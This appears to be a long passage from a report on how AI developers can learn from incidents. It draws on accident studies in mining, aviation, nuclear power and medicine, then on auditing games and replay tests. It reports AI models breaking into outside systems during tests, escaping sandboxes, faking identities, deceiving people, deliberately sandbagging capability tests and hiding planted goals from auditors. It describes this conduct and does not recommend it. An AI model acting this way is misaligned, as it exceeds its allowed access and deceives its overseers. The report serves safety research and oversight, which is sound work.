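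Clearer instructions seem to help, but their effect fades. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays. When it had taken three more steps since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. The runs lasted hundreds or thousands of steps. AISI had also named some systems as off limits in its July tests, but it hadn't said how the models could use the internet.

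Making sure tasks are solvable probably removes one cause of misbehaviour. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks they discussed in their unauthorised messages were among these. But in some of AISI's runs, Mythos 5 misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

Anthropic's newer models also behaved better in simulated versions of the tests, though not perfectly. Because all of these results concern past breaches or simulations, they don't show how often breaches now happen in real tests. A few months without a reported breach wouldn't settle the question either, because Anthropic took about seven months to find its January breach. A similar one in September 2026 might not be found until the following April.

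Developers do far more test runs than model releases, so they could collect better evidence fairly soon. Previously, about one run in 23,500 involved a breach. By the rule of three, Anthropic would need roughly 70,500 runs without a breach to be 95% confident that breaches had become rarer, and it reviewed twice that many runs in July. This calculation assumes that new models and tests resemble the old ones, and that Anthropic checks every run. If it checked only one run in ten, it would need about 705,000 runs.

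## Learning from other firms' accidents and near misses

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic was searching its own records for something similar. To find out whether companies usually learn from each other's failures, researchers have studied industries where failures are easier to count, including coal mining, space launches, banking and railways.

### Evidence from four industries

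In *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, Peter Madsen (2009) studied fatal accidents in American coal mines from 1983 to 2006. The sample included 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents, according to a summary by his university, BYU. In the two years after a fatal accident, the mine where it happened was about 85% less likely to have another. The effect then faded and was gone after about five years. A fatal accident lowered the chance of another at any American mine by only 2.5% to 3%.

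The smaller effect could still have saved more lives because it applied to thousands of mines. A typical mine has a fatal accident about once in 250 years, so an 85% reduction at one mine prevents about 0.003 fatal accidents a year. All the mines together had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 2.5% reduction everywhere prevents about one a year.

Madsen's data couldn't show why mines improved or why the improvement faded. It may have faded because 37% of mine workers left their jobs each year. If all workers were equally likely to leave, only about a tenth of those at a mine during an accident would still be there five years later. At other mines, the improvement grew after three or four years, probably because regulators had tightened the rules by then.

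Madsen and Vinit Desai then studied more than 4,600 space launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again, but they learned little from their successes. After a year, they still had 89% of what they had learned from failures and only 34% of what they had learned from successes. Madsen and Desai inferred these percentages from how quickly the apparent effect of earlier launches wore off.

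Banks seem to learn from the troubles of other institutions in their area. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, studied how the troubles of other banks and of thrifts (savings institutions) affected American banks' chances of survival. Local failures and near-failures improved a bank's chances more than distant ones did. Near-failures of banks helped more than outright failures, which suggests that the benefit didn't come simply from gaining a closed competitor's customers. A bank that nearly fails survives, so others can also see how it recovered. For thrifts, failures and near-failures had about the same effect.

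In *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, Baum and Dahlin (2007) analyzed the accident costs of America's largest freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. Railroads learned more from their own experience when their accident rate was close to the level they aimed for, and more from other railroads' experience when it was well above or below that level. If AI developers behave the same way, a developer that has about as many incidents as it expected may pay little attention to its competitors' accidents.

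*My Accident or Yours?* (Dahlin and Baum, 2025), a later study of the same period, found that railroads learned more from other railroads' accidents than from their own. The lessons came mostly through third parties. An outside agency investigated an accident and recommended changes, or a regulator noticed a pattern across many accidents and changed the rules.

### A method that finds learning in random numbers

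Some of these results may be statistical illusions. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) tested a common method that predicts an organisation's next result from its running totals of past successes and failures. The test used simulated records of 1,000 attempts, in which every attempt had a 1% chance of failing whatever had happened before. Since no learning was possible, the method should have produced a significant effect in only about 5% of the simulations, but it produced one in most of them.

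A short example shows part of the reason. Suppose a company launches nine rockets successfully, the tenth explodes and the eleventh succeeds. Both of the last two launches came after nine successes, but the tenth came after no failures and failed, while the eleventh came after one failure and succeeded. Comparing launches with the same number of past successes will therefore make it look as if the company learned from the explosion, even if it learned nothing. If the eleventh rocket had also exploded, the same illusion would have appeared once a later launch succeeded, because the number of past successes stays at nine until then.

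Running totals also include every past result, so chance fluctuations build up in them instead of cancelling out. This makes ordinary significance tests much too easy to pass.

Bennett and Snyder then tried the method on 41,704 real liver transplants at 99 American centres. It produced an apparent learning effect, but only half as large as the one it produced when they replaced the real outcomes with random ones. They also applied a sounder method, which looks only at recent operations, to all 111,719 transplants in their data and found almost no sign of learning. If a centre's previous patient had died within a day, the next patient was about 0.7 percentage points more likely to die within a day, compared with a usual risk of about 1.1%. Deaths may cluster because a centre has a bad week or a run of very sick patients. The test looked back no more than ten operations, so it could have missed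 lessons that take doctors months to work out.

Bennett and Snyder list both Madsen and Desai's launch study and Baum and Dahlin's 2007 study among the work that used this kind of method, so the launch study's main result is now in doubt. Bennett and Snyder didn't repeat either analysis and don't claim to have refuted them, because the original researchers' adjustments may have reduced the problem.

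Findings about learning from others are somewhat safer because the illusion in the rocket example comes from an organisation's own record, which doesn't include competitors' explosions. But running totals can mislead here as well. If better brakes made railroads safer while the industry's cumulative accident count kept rising, a researcher fitting a model could easily attribute the improvement to the accidents. Madsen's coal study and Kim and Miner's bank study are not on the list, but that doesn't prove they avoid the problem.

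### Coal mines again, without the running totals

*Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) provides better evidence that firms react to other firms' accidents. The study followed underground coal mines from 2000 to 2014 and compared each mine's results before and after a disaster, defined as an accident that killed at least five people. In the second year after a disaster at another mine in the same state, the death rate was 80% lower than average and the rate of less severe accidents was 18% lower. The study mostly found that mines hadn't already been changing before the disasters.

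America had only about five such disasters in those years, so the true effect on deaths could be much smaller or larger than 80%. The effect also seems to have been limited to mines in the same state as the disaster. An earlier version of the research, *Fatalities and Disasters in Coal Mining*, found no significant effect on mines nationwide.

Gowrisankaran and colleagues found that after a single death at a mine, minor accidents there fell but severe ones did not change significantly, even though inspectors visited more often. This is hard to reconcile with Madsen's 85% figure. Severe accidents at any one mine are so rare that 15 years of data could miss a real effect, but the large effect Madsen found needs stronger evidence than it has. There is better evidence that firms become more careful after a major disaster nearby.

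The mines may have become more careful without learning anything new. After a disaster, output per hour of work fell by 11% and the number of coal-mining managers in the state rose by 41%. Inspections of other mines in the state did not increase. Gowrisankaran and colleagues think that managers expected more blame and higher costs from another accident, or came to see accidents as more likely, and so gave up some production for safety. They estimate that the lost production was worth about 2.5 times as much as the prevented deaths and injuries. An AI developer could likewise slow everything down after a competitor's accident without knowing which safeguard would have prevented it.

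### What makes a lesson travel

Organisations learn more from severe failures than from mild ones. In Madsen's study, a minor accident at a mine made a fatal one there only 7% less likely, and the effect lasted only a year. Madsen and Desai also report in their abstract that the size of a failure affects how well launch organisations learn from it.

NASA investigated a near miss in 2002 much less thoroughly than a similar accident in 2003. According to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), a piece of insulating foam broke off during a launch of the space shuttle *Atlantis* in 2002 and damaged one of its boosters, but the mission went well and NASA investigated very little. In January 2003 foam struck *Columbia* during its launch, and the damage later destroyed the shuttle and killed its crew of seven.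 Investigators then went through 30,000 documents, interviewed more than 200 people and recommended 29 changes. NASA could have learned most of what it needed to know about the foam after the *Atlantis* flight.

Organisations also learn more from others that are similar to them. Banks learned most from local trouble, and coal mines reacted to disasters in their own state. For AI developers, using the same kind of model, test or vendor probably matters more than location. Anthropic's breaches, for example, were an urgent warning to other customers of the same vendor, Irregular, wherever they were based.

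Dahlin and Baum found that railroads learned more from an outside agency's recommendations than from its analyses. A developer can follow a recommendation like "check whether your test machines can reach the internet" the same afternoon, but after reading a long account of why a model attacked a website, it still has to decide what to do.

Kristina Dahlin says in a Copenhagen Business School article that people treat success as proof that nobody made an error, and failure as proof that somebody did. Most errors cause no failure, and many failures have causes other than error. An organisation that finds someone to blame may therefore accept a clear but wrong explanation and stop looking before it finds the cause.

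An experiment in *Learning from others' failures* (Bledow, Carette and colleagues, 2017) suggests that people pay more attention to stories about failure than to stories about success, even when the lesson is the same. In management training, some people heard about an entrepreneur who paid for market research, learned that students wouldn't buy expensive coffee and opened a successful café elsewhere. Others heard that the entrepreneur skipped the research, opened near the university and went out of business. Those who heard failure stories thought about them more and applied the lessons better to a new task. The effect was strongest in people who already saw failures as a chance to learn. The researchers controlled which stories people heard, so this result doesn't have the problem with running totals, though a training exercise is much simpler than running a company.

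### How pilots report near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The US government soon set up the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System to spread such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others who see something dangerous can report it to NASA, whose staff anonymise the reports, look for hazards and send out alerts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally waives the penalty if a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days. This waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

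Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs, the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body other than the regulator. NASA has no power over airlines, so pilots have less reason to fear reporting to it. The FAA also involved the industry early in designing the system. It has received more than two million reports, and some contained information that no other source had.

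Near misses are worth collecting because they are more common than accidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that they can be up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm. An AI industry that makes 60 releases a year would need about 77 years to tell a practice with a 1% accident rate from one with a 2% rate, as calculated earlier. If near misses were ten times as common as accidents under both practices, about 390 releases, or six and a half years, would be enough. The comparison would work only if developers reported near misses equally well under both practices.

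The reporting system is itself a safety practice whose payoff is hard to see, because nobody can say how many crashes it has prevented. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, cockpit warning systems and training have improved too, and there is no way to observe how safe American aviation would be without the system.

The Federal Railroad Administration copied much of the design of aviation's confidential reporting system and also had NASA run the railway version, but only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined. Some later left because they thought the scheme was ineffective. Without enough companies taking part, the railways couldn't get the same results as aviation.

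### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they worked out the problem in time. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor urged it to warn other plants with the same design, but the company did not send a warning. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there also cut back the water, and about half of the core melted.

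The American utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Its inspection teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, spend about two weeks at a site watching how people work. INPO also analyses accidents and near misses at every plant and tells the others what to change. Because it does its own inspections, it can discover problems that a plant's staff have missed or would rather not report.

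INPO gives each plant a rating and doesn't publish it, but the chief executives of other utilities can learn it, and few executives want their peers to know they run the worst plant in the country. The industry's mutual insurer has also taken the ratings into account when setting premiums, so a poor rating can raise a utility's premiums.

The utilities have strong reasons to care about each other's safety. Under American law, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors must help pay, with a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. An accident may also turn the public against every plant. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Germany closed eight of its own reactors and decided to phase out the rest. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

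American plants have become much more reliable since INPO began. In the early 1980s a typical reactor had several unplanned emergency shutdowns a year, and by the 2000s it had fewer than one. INPO very likely contributed, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Competition may also have helped. Gowrisankaran and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Hausman, which found that plants became both safer and more efficient after states opened their electricity markets to competition.

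Private pressure has sometimes been too weak. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the utility, and its top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had much more force after a regulator that could close the plant had acted.

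Inspectors can also miss things. INPO had been inspecting the Davis-Besse nuclear plant for about two decades when, in 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole through most of the reactor's thick steel lid. Only a thin inner layer of steel was holding back the pressure.

### What frontier developers share

The Frontier Model Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share certain information about risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers:

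- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in models and their safeguards, such as "jailbreaks", which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules.
- Threats are attempts to break into models or manipulate them, including information about who is behind the attempts.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

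The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participating companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use the information they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve a monitor or design a test. This rule makes it safer to share a secret with a competitor, though violations by the competitor's engineers may be hard to prove.

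The Frontier Model Forum said in May 2026 that the first year of its information-sharing agreement had led to concrete safety improvements at member companies. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* says members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for prompts that could help either legitimate researchers or attackers. Neither the document nor the May 2026 statement gives the number of reports or describes a harm that sharing prevented, so outsiders have to trust the Forum's claim of improvements.

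Jailbreaks are probably the easiest thing for the members to share usefully. If one developer finds a trick that works on its own model, another can test it on theirs the same day, without waiting for a disaster to learn whether it works.

The agreement seems less suited to accidents like the July 2026 breaches. An internet connection left open in a vendor's test is a fault in the test's set-up, which doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories. Members could report what the model did through that connection as a capability of concern. But according to the published accounts, the warning to OpenAI came from Irregular, which is not a member of the Forum.

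The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier companies and to explore sharing it with governments. Wider membership would spread warnings further, but it could make companies less willing to share secrets, because six companies that know each other well can be more candid than a larger group.

### Should near misses be voluntary?

The Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory incident reports. It says in its May 2026 paper that voluntary channels are generally better suited to near misses and early warning signs. If the law required companies to report every odd thing a model did, regulators could receive so many reports that they missed the important ones. Companies might also stop telling each other about small problems if doing so triggered a legal duty to tell the government.

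Aviation gives this view some support. Wei and Heim find that researchers broadly agree people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses. They also find that few reporting systems both help people learn and hold them accountable, because a person who expects a fine is less likely to volunteer information.

But the Forum represents the companies that would have to report, so it has an interest in the answer. It also argues as if mandatory reporting had to be punitive, when a law could require confidential near-miss reports and bar punishment for their contents. Wei and Heim note that near-miss reporting can be mandatory, although it usually isn't. Voluntary sharing among six companies also leaves out nearly all deployers, many smaller developers and vendors such as Irregular, any of which could have the same problem.

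In August 2026, a group of over 120 technology organisations, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for confidential reports of security incidents and near misses. According to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), members would analyse the reports together, and no single vendor could control the findings. The exchange could then publish tests and recommended settings for others to reuse, similar to the third-party recommendations that worked for railways. Like the railway scheme, it will depend on how many companies send in reports.

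### What the law makes developers report

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include deaths and injuries caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Members of the public can report incidents too. The state keeps the reports confidential but must publish an anonymised summary every year, starting in 2027.

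The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Article 73 sets separate reporting duties for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine. "Serious" covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. Wei and Heim find this definition somewhat ambiguous. Companies can file an incomplete first report and add details later, which Wei and Heim think may suit severe AI incidents because investigations take time.

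Both laws mainly cover harm that has already happened. Most of the test breaches of 2026 injured nobody, so many of them probably fell below the legal thresholds. A developer could have followed both laws without disclosing the near misses its competitors most needed to know about.

Mandatory reporting can still change how companies behave if the rules are worded tightly. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's 2023 study of American state laws on cybersecurity incidents. Where companies had to report incidents to the state's attorney general, consumers made about 10% fewer complaints of identity theft. Some states exempted thefts of encrypted data, so companies didn't report them even when the thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole had about 13% fewer complaints about data breaches.

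### Why companies keep quiet

A company that discloses a near miss usually bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a developer discovers that its model briefly broke into an outside system and did little damage. Disclosing this would cost $10 million in lost business and legal fees. Hiding it would cost $50 million if the incident came out, but the chance of that is only 5%, so the average cost of hiding it is $2.5 million. A company that cared only about money would keep quiet, even if a warning would save its competitors $30 million.

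Lawmakers could make hiding an incident more expensive, but in this example the cost of getting caught would have to exceed $200 million, and California's largest fine is $1 million per violation. Alternatively, outside assessors could raise the chance of discovery above 20%, or a confidential reporting channel could cut the cost of disclosure to, say, $1 million. The aviation system lowers the cost of disclosure for pilots in roughly this way.

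Wei and Heim report that people and companies often give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as main reasons for not reporting incidents. In one survey, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Some companies that fear lawsuits deliberately keep fewer records, which makes it harder for anyone, including the company itself, to find out what went wrong. Others settle lawsuits confidentially, so the public never learns about the defect.

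Disclosure can also damage a company's reputation, especially when its competitors stay silent. Customers who read about one developer's breach may move to another that had the same kind of breach and said nothing. Developers also worry, as they did about assessors' reports, that an honest account will help competitors build better models.

Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, gives companies another reason to hesitate. Sharing a jailbreak is unlikely to cause legal trouble, but an agreement to delay new models could look like a plan to restrict supply. The Forum included legal protections in its agreement for this reason.

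In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to wait for an antitrust exemption before working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that the work had been under way for several weeks and that collective safety mattered more than the exemption. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that he compared the work to airlines' long-standing cooperation on safety. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would create a limited exemption for sharing information about biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. It might not protect a discussion of why a model ignored its instructions during a test, unless the companies could describe the incident as a cyberattack.

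### AI's channels beside the older ones

| | Aviation reporting system | INPO | Frontier Model Forum | California and EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Pilots, controllers and other individuals | Plant operators, plus INPO's own inspectors | Member companies | Developers |
| Who receives the reports | NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines | INPO, which the operators fund | Other members | Government bodies |
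| Near misses | Yes | Yes | If they fit the agreed categories | Mostly not |
| Protection for those who report | Anonymity and limited immunity | Privacy within the industry | Confidentiality and limits on use | Some confidentiality, no general immunity |
| Who learns the lessons | Anyone | All American nuclear operators | Member companies | Mainly the authorities, though California will publish summaries |
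| Reason to take part | Immunity | Peer pressure and insurance costs | Useful information from others | Legal penalties |

No AI channel in the table has inspectors like INPO's. The Forum depends on what its members choose to share, and governments depend on developers to notice and report their own incidents. The METR staff who now work inside Anthropic come closer, but they can't yet compare every developer by the same standard, and no insurer uses their findings to set a developer's premiums.

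The aviation system's main incentive would be hard to copy. A pilot who breaks a rule can lose a licence, so a promise of leniency is valuable. Engineers at AI companies don't need a licence, and they have more to fear from their employer than from a regulator. SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation when they report serious dangers, which may help in the worst cases. But it gives an engineer little reason to report a small near miss. Wei and Heim point out that labour unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, and AI companies have almost no unions.

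Competition may be the hardest difference to overcome. When the nuclear utilities founded INPO, most of them had a monopoly in their own region, so a utility that told another about a faulty valve didn't risk losing customers to it. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. An accident at one company can hurt them all by bringing stricter laws, like those proposed in Congress after the July breaches, but it can also send customers to that company's competitors. The developers have no shared insurance that would make each pay for the others' accidents.

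## Testing safety practices without waiting for accidents

A company can learn whether a safety practice works without waiting for an accident, its own or a competitor's. It can use the practice with one group and not another, then compare the results. It can plant faults and count how many the practice detects. It can also recreate the conditions of an old failure many times, or ask a competitor to run the test.

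All of these methods rely on a proxy measure, such as a test score, that can be measured now and used in place of the harm one cares about. Researchers have compared groups in this way to study surgical checklists and anti-phishing training, two practices that thousands of organisations had already copied. In both cases, some early results looked much better than later ones.

### Surgical checklists

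The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity before the first cut. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes et al., 2009) tested it at eight hospitals in eight countries, including Canada and Tanzania. The study compared patients treated before the hospitals introduced the checklist with other patients treated afterwards, and found that the death rate fell by almost half.

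Hospitals around the world then quickly adopted the checklist. Ontario had a policy that encouraged every hospital to use it. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) made the same kind of comparison there on a much larger scale and found no significant improvement.

| | Eight hospitals, 2007–2008 | 101 hospitals in Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
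| Patients or operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

The checklist could still be useful despite the Ontario result. The small fall in deaths could easily be chance, but if it was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months. The data are consistent with anything from a 20% drop in the odds of dying to a 3% rise, but not with a fall of nearly half.

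Staff may have used the checklist less carefully in Ontario. The eight hospitals had joined a programme to try it out, while many Ontario hospitals were complying with a policy. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, doubted that staff there were using it as often as their hospitals reported, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Researchers later filmed 45 gynaecological operations in one operating room for *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* The videos showed staff completing 47% of the checklist's items, while the patients' records listed 89% as complete.

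Careless use probably can't explain the whole difference. Complications fell by 36% at the eight hospitals. If Ontario's staff did half the checklist and got half the benefit, complications should have fallen by about 18%, but the Ontario data make a fall of more than 10% unlikely. Either the original estimate was too high or the checklist works only when a team does nearly all of it.

Neither study had a control group, so anything else that changed at the same time could have affected the results. A Scottish study came closer to having one. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that deaths among surgical patients were 36.6% lower once hospitals had the checklist, while patients who had no surgery showed no similar improvement. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, and other parts of that programme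 may explain some of the drop.

Researchers who measure many outcomes can also find an improvement by luck. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 studies, including an American one that compared deaths and eight measures of infection. Infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but none of the other eight outcomes changed significantly. If a checklist did nothing and the nine outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant would still be 37%.

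In *Safety of surgery*, González Mariño (2024) reviewed three meta-analyses of the surgical checklist. All three found fewer deaths and complications, but González Mariño rated confidence in them as critically low because most of the underlying studies were observational. The checklist probably helps teams that use it properly, but less than the 2009 figures suggested.

### Anti-phishing training

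Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff fake ones and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. American health officials recommend that medium and large healthcare organisations do this every month, and selling the service is a multi-billion-dollar industry.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a randomised trial among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The hospital randomly assigned them to five groups of about 3,950, and each employee got one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Control-group employees who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a lesson, which was either a plain page or an interactive exercise, and covered either phishing in general or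 the email they had just fallen for.

People in the groups with lessons clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of people clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about a new vacation policy.

This variation can mislead an employer that has no control group. If it sends the vacation email in January and the password email in August, its click rate will fall from 31% to 2% even if nobody has learned anything. Some earlier workplace studies reported falling click rates but had no proper control group. Other studies tested volunteers in laboratories, and in one of them the volunteers spent 15 minutes on the training. At the hospital, by contrast, over half of the lessons ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of the lessons.

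People who completed an interactive lesson were about 19% less likely to click later than people who were shown one but didn't finish it. Careful people may be more likely to finish lessons, but Ho and colleagues think the lesson itself probably helped, because people who finished the plain pages did no better than those who closed them.

An earlier trial with 14,000 employees of another organisation had even worse results. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain et al., 2021) reports that 801 people who received training clicked on at least two fake emails, compared with 647 who received none. A specialist company had designed the lesson according to accepted best practice. In a smaller follow-up described by Ho and colleagues, training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning people of consequences if they clicked again. The reminder may have been the useful part of the training, and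 a reminder costs much less than a lesson.

Even a real drop in clicks may do little to prevent break-ins. Suppose an attacker emails 50 employees and needs only one of them to click. If each has a 10% chance of clicking, the attacker succeeds 99.5% of the time. If training lowers that chance to 8.3%, the attacker still succeeds 98.7% of the time.

A deployer could run a similar trial on a safeguard against common harms. A bank with 40 branches might introduce a chatbot monitor at a few branches each month, in random order, and compare the number of harmful answers at branches with and without it. Every branch would eventually get the monitor, and the rollout would give the bank evidence of whether it works.

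### Planting faults

When real faults are too rare to test a safety practice on, researchers can run an auditing game, in which one group plants a fault in a model and another tries to find it. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it predicted the scoring system used in its training would reward, even where users would dislike the result. Four teams that knew nothing about this objective then searched for it. The three that could examine the model's inner workings and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model as a customer would, did not.

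The result supports giving outside assessors more access than customers get. But four teams are a small sample, and they all searched the same model, so the result doesn't show how well their methods would find other faults.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection, of 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or excessive deference to users, and the researchers trained it not to confess when asked. They had an AI investigator search the models for these behaviours with different sets of tools. Because they could test each set on the same models, they could compare the tools themselves, which few AI safety studies do. The most effective tools used other AI models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation.

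How easily the investigator found a behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it. Behaviours a model had learned from invented documents were easier to find than those it had learned from demonstrations, and better training in concealment made behaviours harder to find. A company that tested its auditors only on behaviours that were easy to find would overestimate their ability.

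Some planted faults evade every standard detection method. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A model that did this in a dangerous-capability test would look safer than it was. The opposing team questioned the models, examined their internals and trained them further, but couldn't reliably identify which ones were deliberately underperforming.

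Training each model on a single correct demonstration of the task did bring out the fakers' full ability every time. But it also improved some of the honest models, so an auditor who treated any improvement as evidence of faking would have accused them too. The technique may still be very useful to a developer that only wants to know how capable its model is.

### What finding 18 out of 20 proves

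Suppose a developer plants 20 faults in its test logs and a review finds 18 of them. The best estimate of the review's detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. A review that catches 68% of such faults on average would still find 18 or more in about one of every 40 tests.

Now suppose the same review also finds nine real faults. The number it missed depends on how hard real faults are to find compared with planted ones:

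| Chance of finding a real fault | Estimated real faults | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, the same as for planted faults | 10 | 1 |
| 68%, the low end of the interval | 13 | 4 |
| 45%, half as high as for planted faults | 20 | 11 |
| 10% | 90 | 81 |

The developer can't tell from the 18 successes which row it is in. The successes also don't show whether the review would catch kinds of fault that nobody planted. A review could find every open internet connection and still miss that a model was flattering its users. If the review couldn't detect a quarter of the real faults, a 90% detection rate for the rest would mean 67.5% overall.

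The developer should also plant different kinds of fault. If all 20 are of one kind, the result mostly measures how well the review catches that kind.

The score also doesn't measure how many false alarms the review raises. In Anthropic's hacking tests, about one run in 23,500 involved a breach. At that rate, a monitor that caught 90% of breaches and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs would raise about 235 false alarms for every breach that occurred, and staff might soon stop reading its warnings. Testers therefore need to include plenty of logs with nothing wrong in the test.

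Still, planted faults let a developer compare two practices quickly. The developer would need about 60 planted faults for each practice, by the earlier comparison formula, to tell a review that finds 90% of faults from one that finds 70%. A security team could plant those 120 faults in a few weeks, whereas a comparison based on real accidents could take decades.

The usual objection to planted faults is that they are easier to find than natural ones, because people tend to invent recognisable faults. Developers can partly address this by reusing real faults. They can also have a separate team invent faults and add them to the normal workload without warning the reviewers, because a reviewer who knows there are exactly 20 faults to find will probably try harder than usual, as the volunteers did in the laboratory phishing studies. Airports use this method when they insert images of weapons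 into X-rays of ordinary bags.

### Replaying a failure

Developers can also recreate a situation that went wrong and run it many times. After its models broke into outside systems, Anthropic built a simulated hacking test whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into someone else's system. In 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 did at least one of these things 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

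Anthropic also gave its models ordinary coding and data tasks that they could finish only by getting out of their sandbox, the closed environment they were supposed to stay in.

| Model | Severe harm in the hacking test | Attempted escapes in ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
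| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Sonnet 5 was the safest model on the hacking test, but Mythos 5.1 was the safest on the escape test. In its written summary, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to try to escape, although its own figures put Sonnet 4.6 higher. With 150 runs per model, each rate in the hacking test would have a margin of error of roughly five to eight points, so the difference between 31% and 33% is too small to tell those models apart.

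The rates also can't be used to predict how often breaches will happen in practice, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often models face impossible tasks or unclear permissions in normal use. The drop from 82% to about 32% is good evidence that the newer models behave better in this situation, but real breaches may not fall by the same proportion.

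Anthropic tested its models on a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack and included one that it expected to fail, known as a positive control. None of the eight ordinary models attacked the simulated site, but the control, a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat on its tasks, did so in 38% of runs. Without it, the eight scores of zero could have meant either that the models were safe or that the test could not detect unsafe ones.

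### Using replays to compare safeguards

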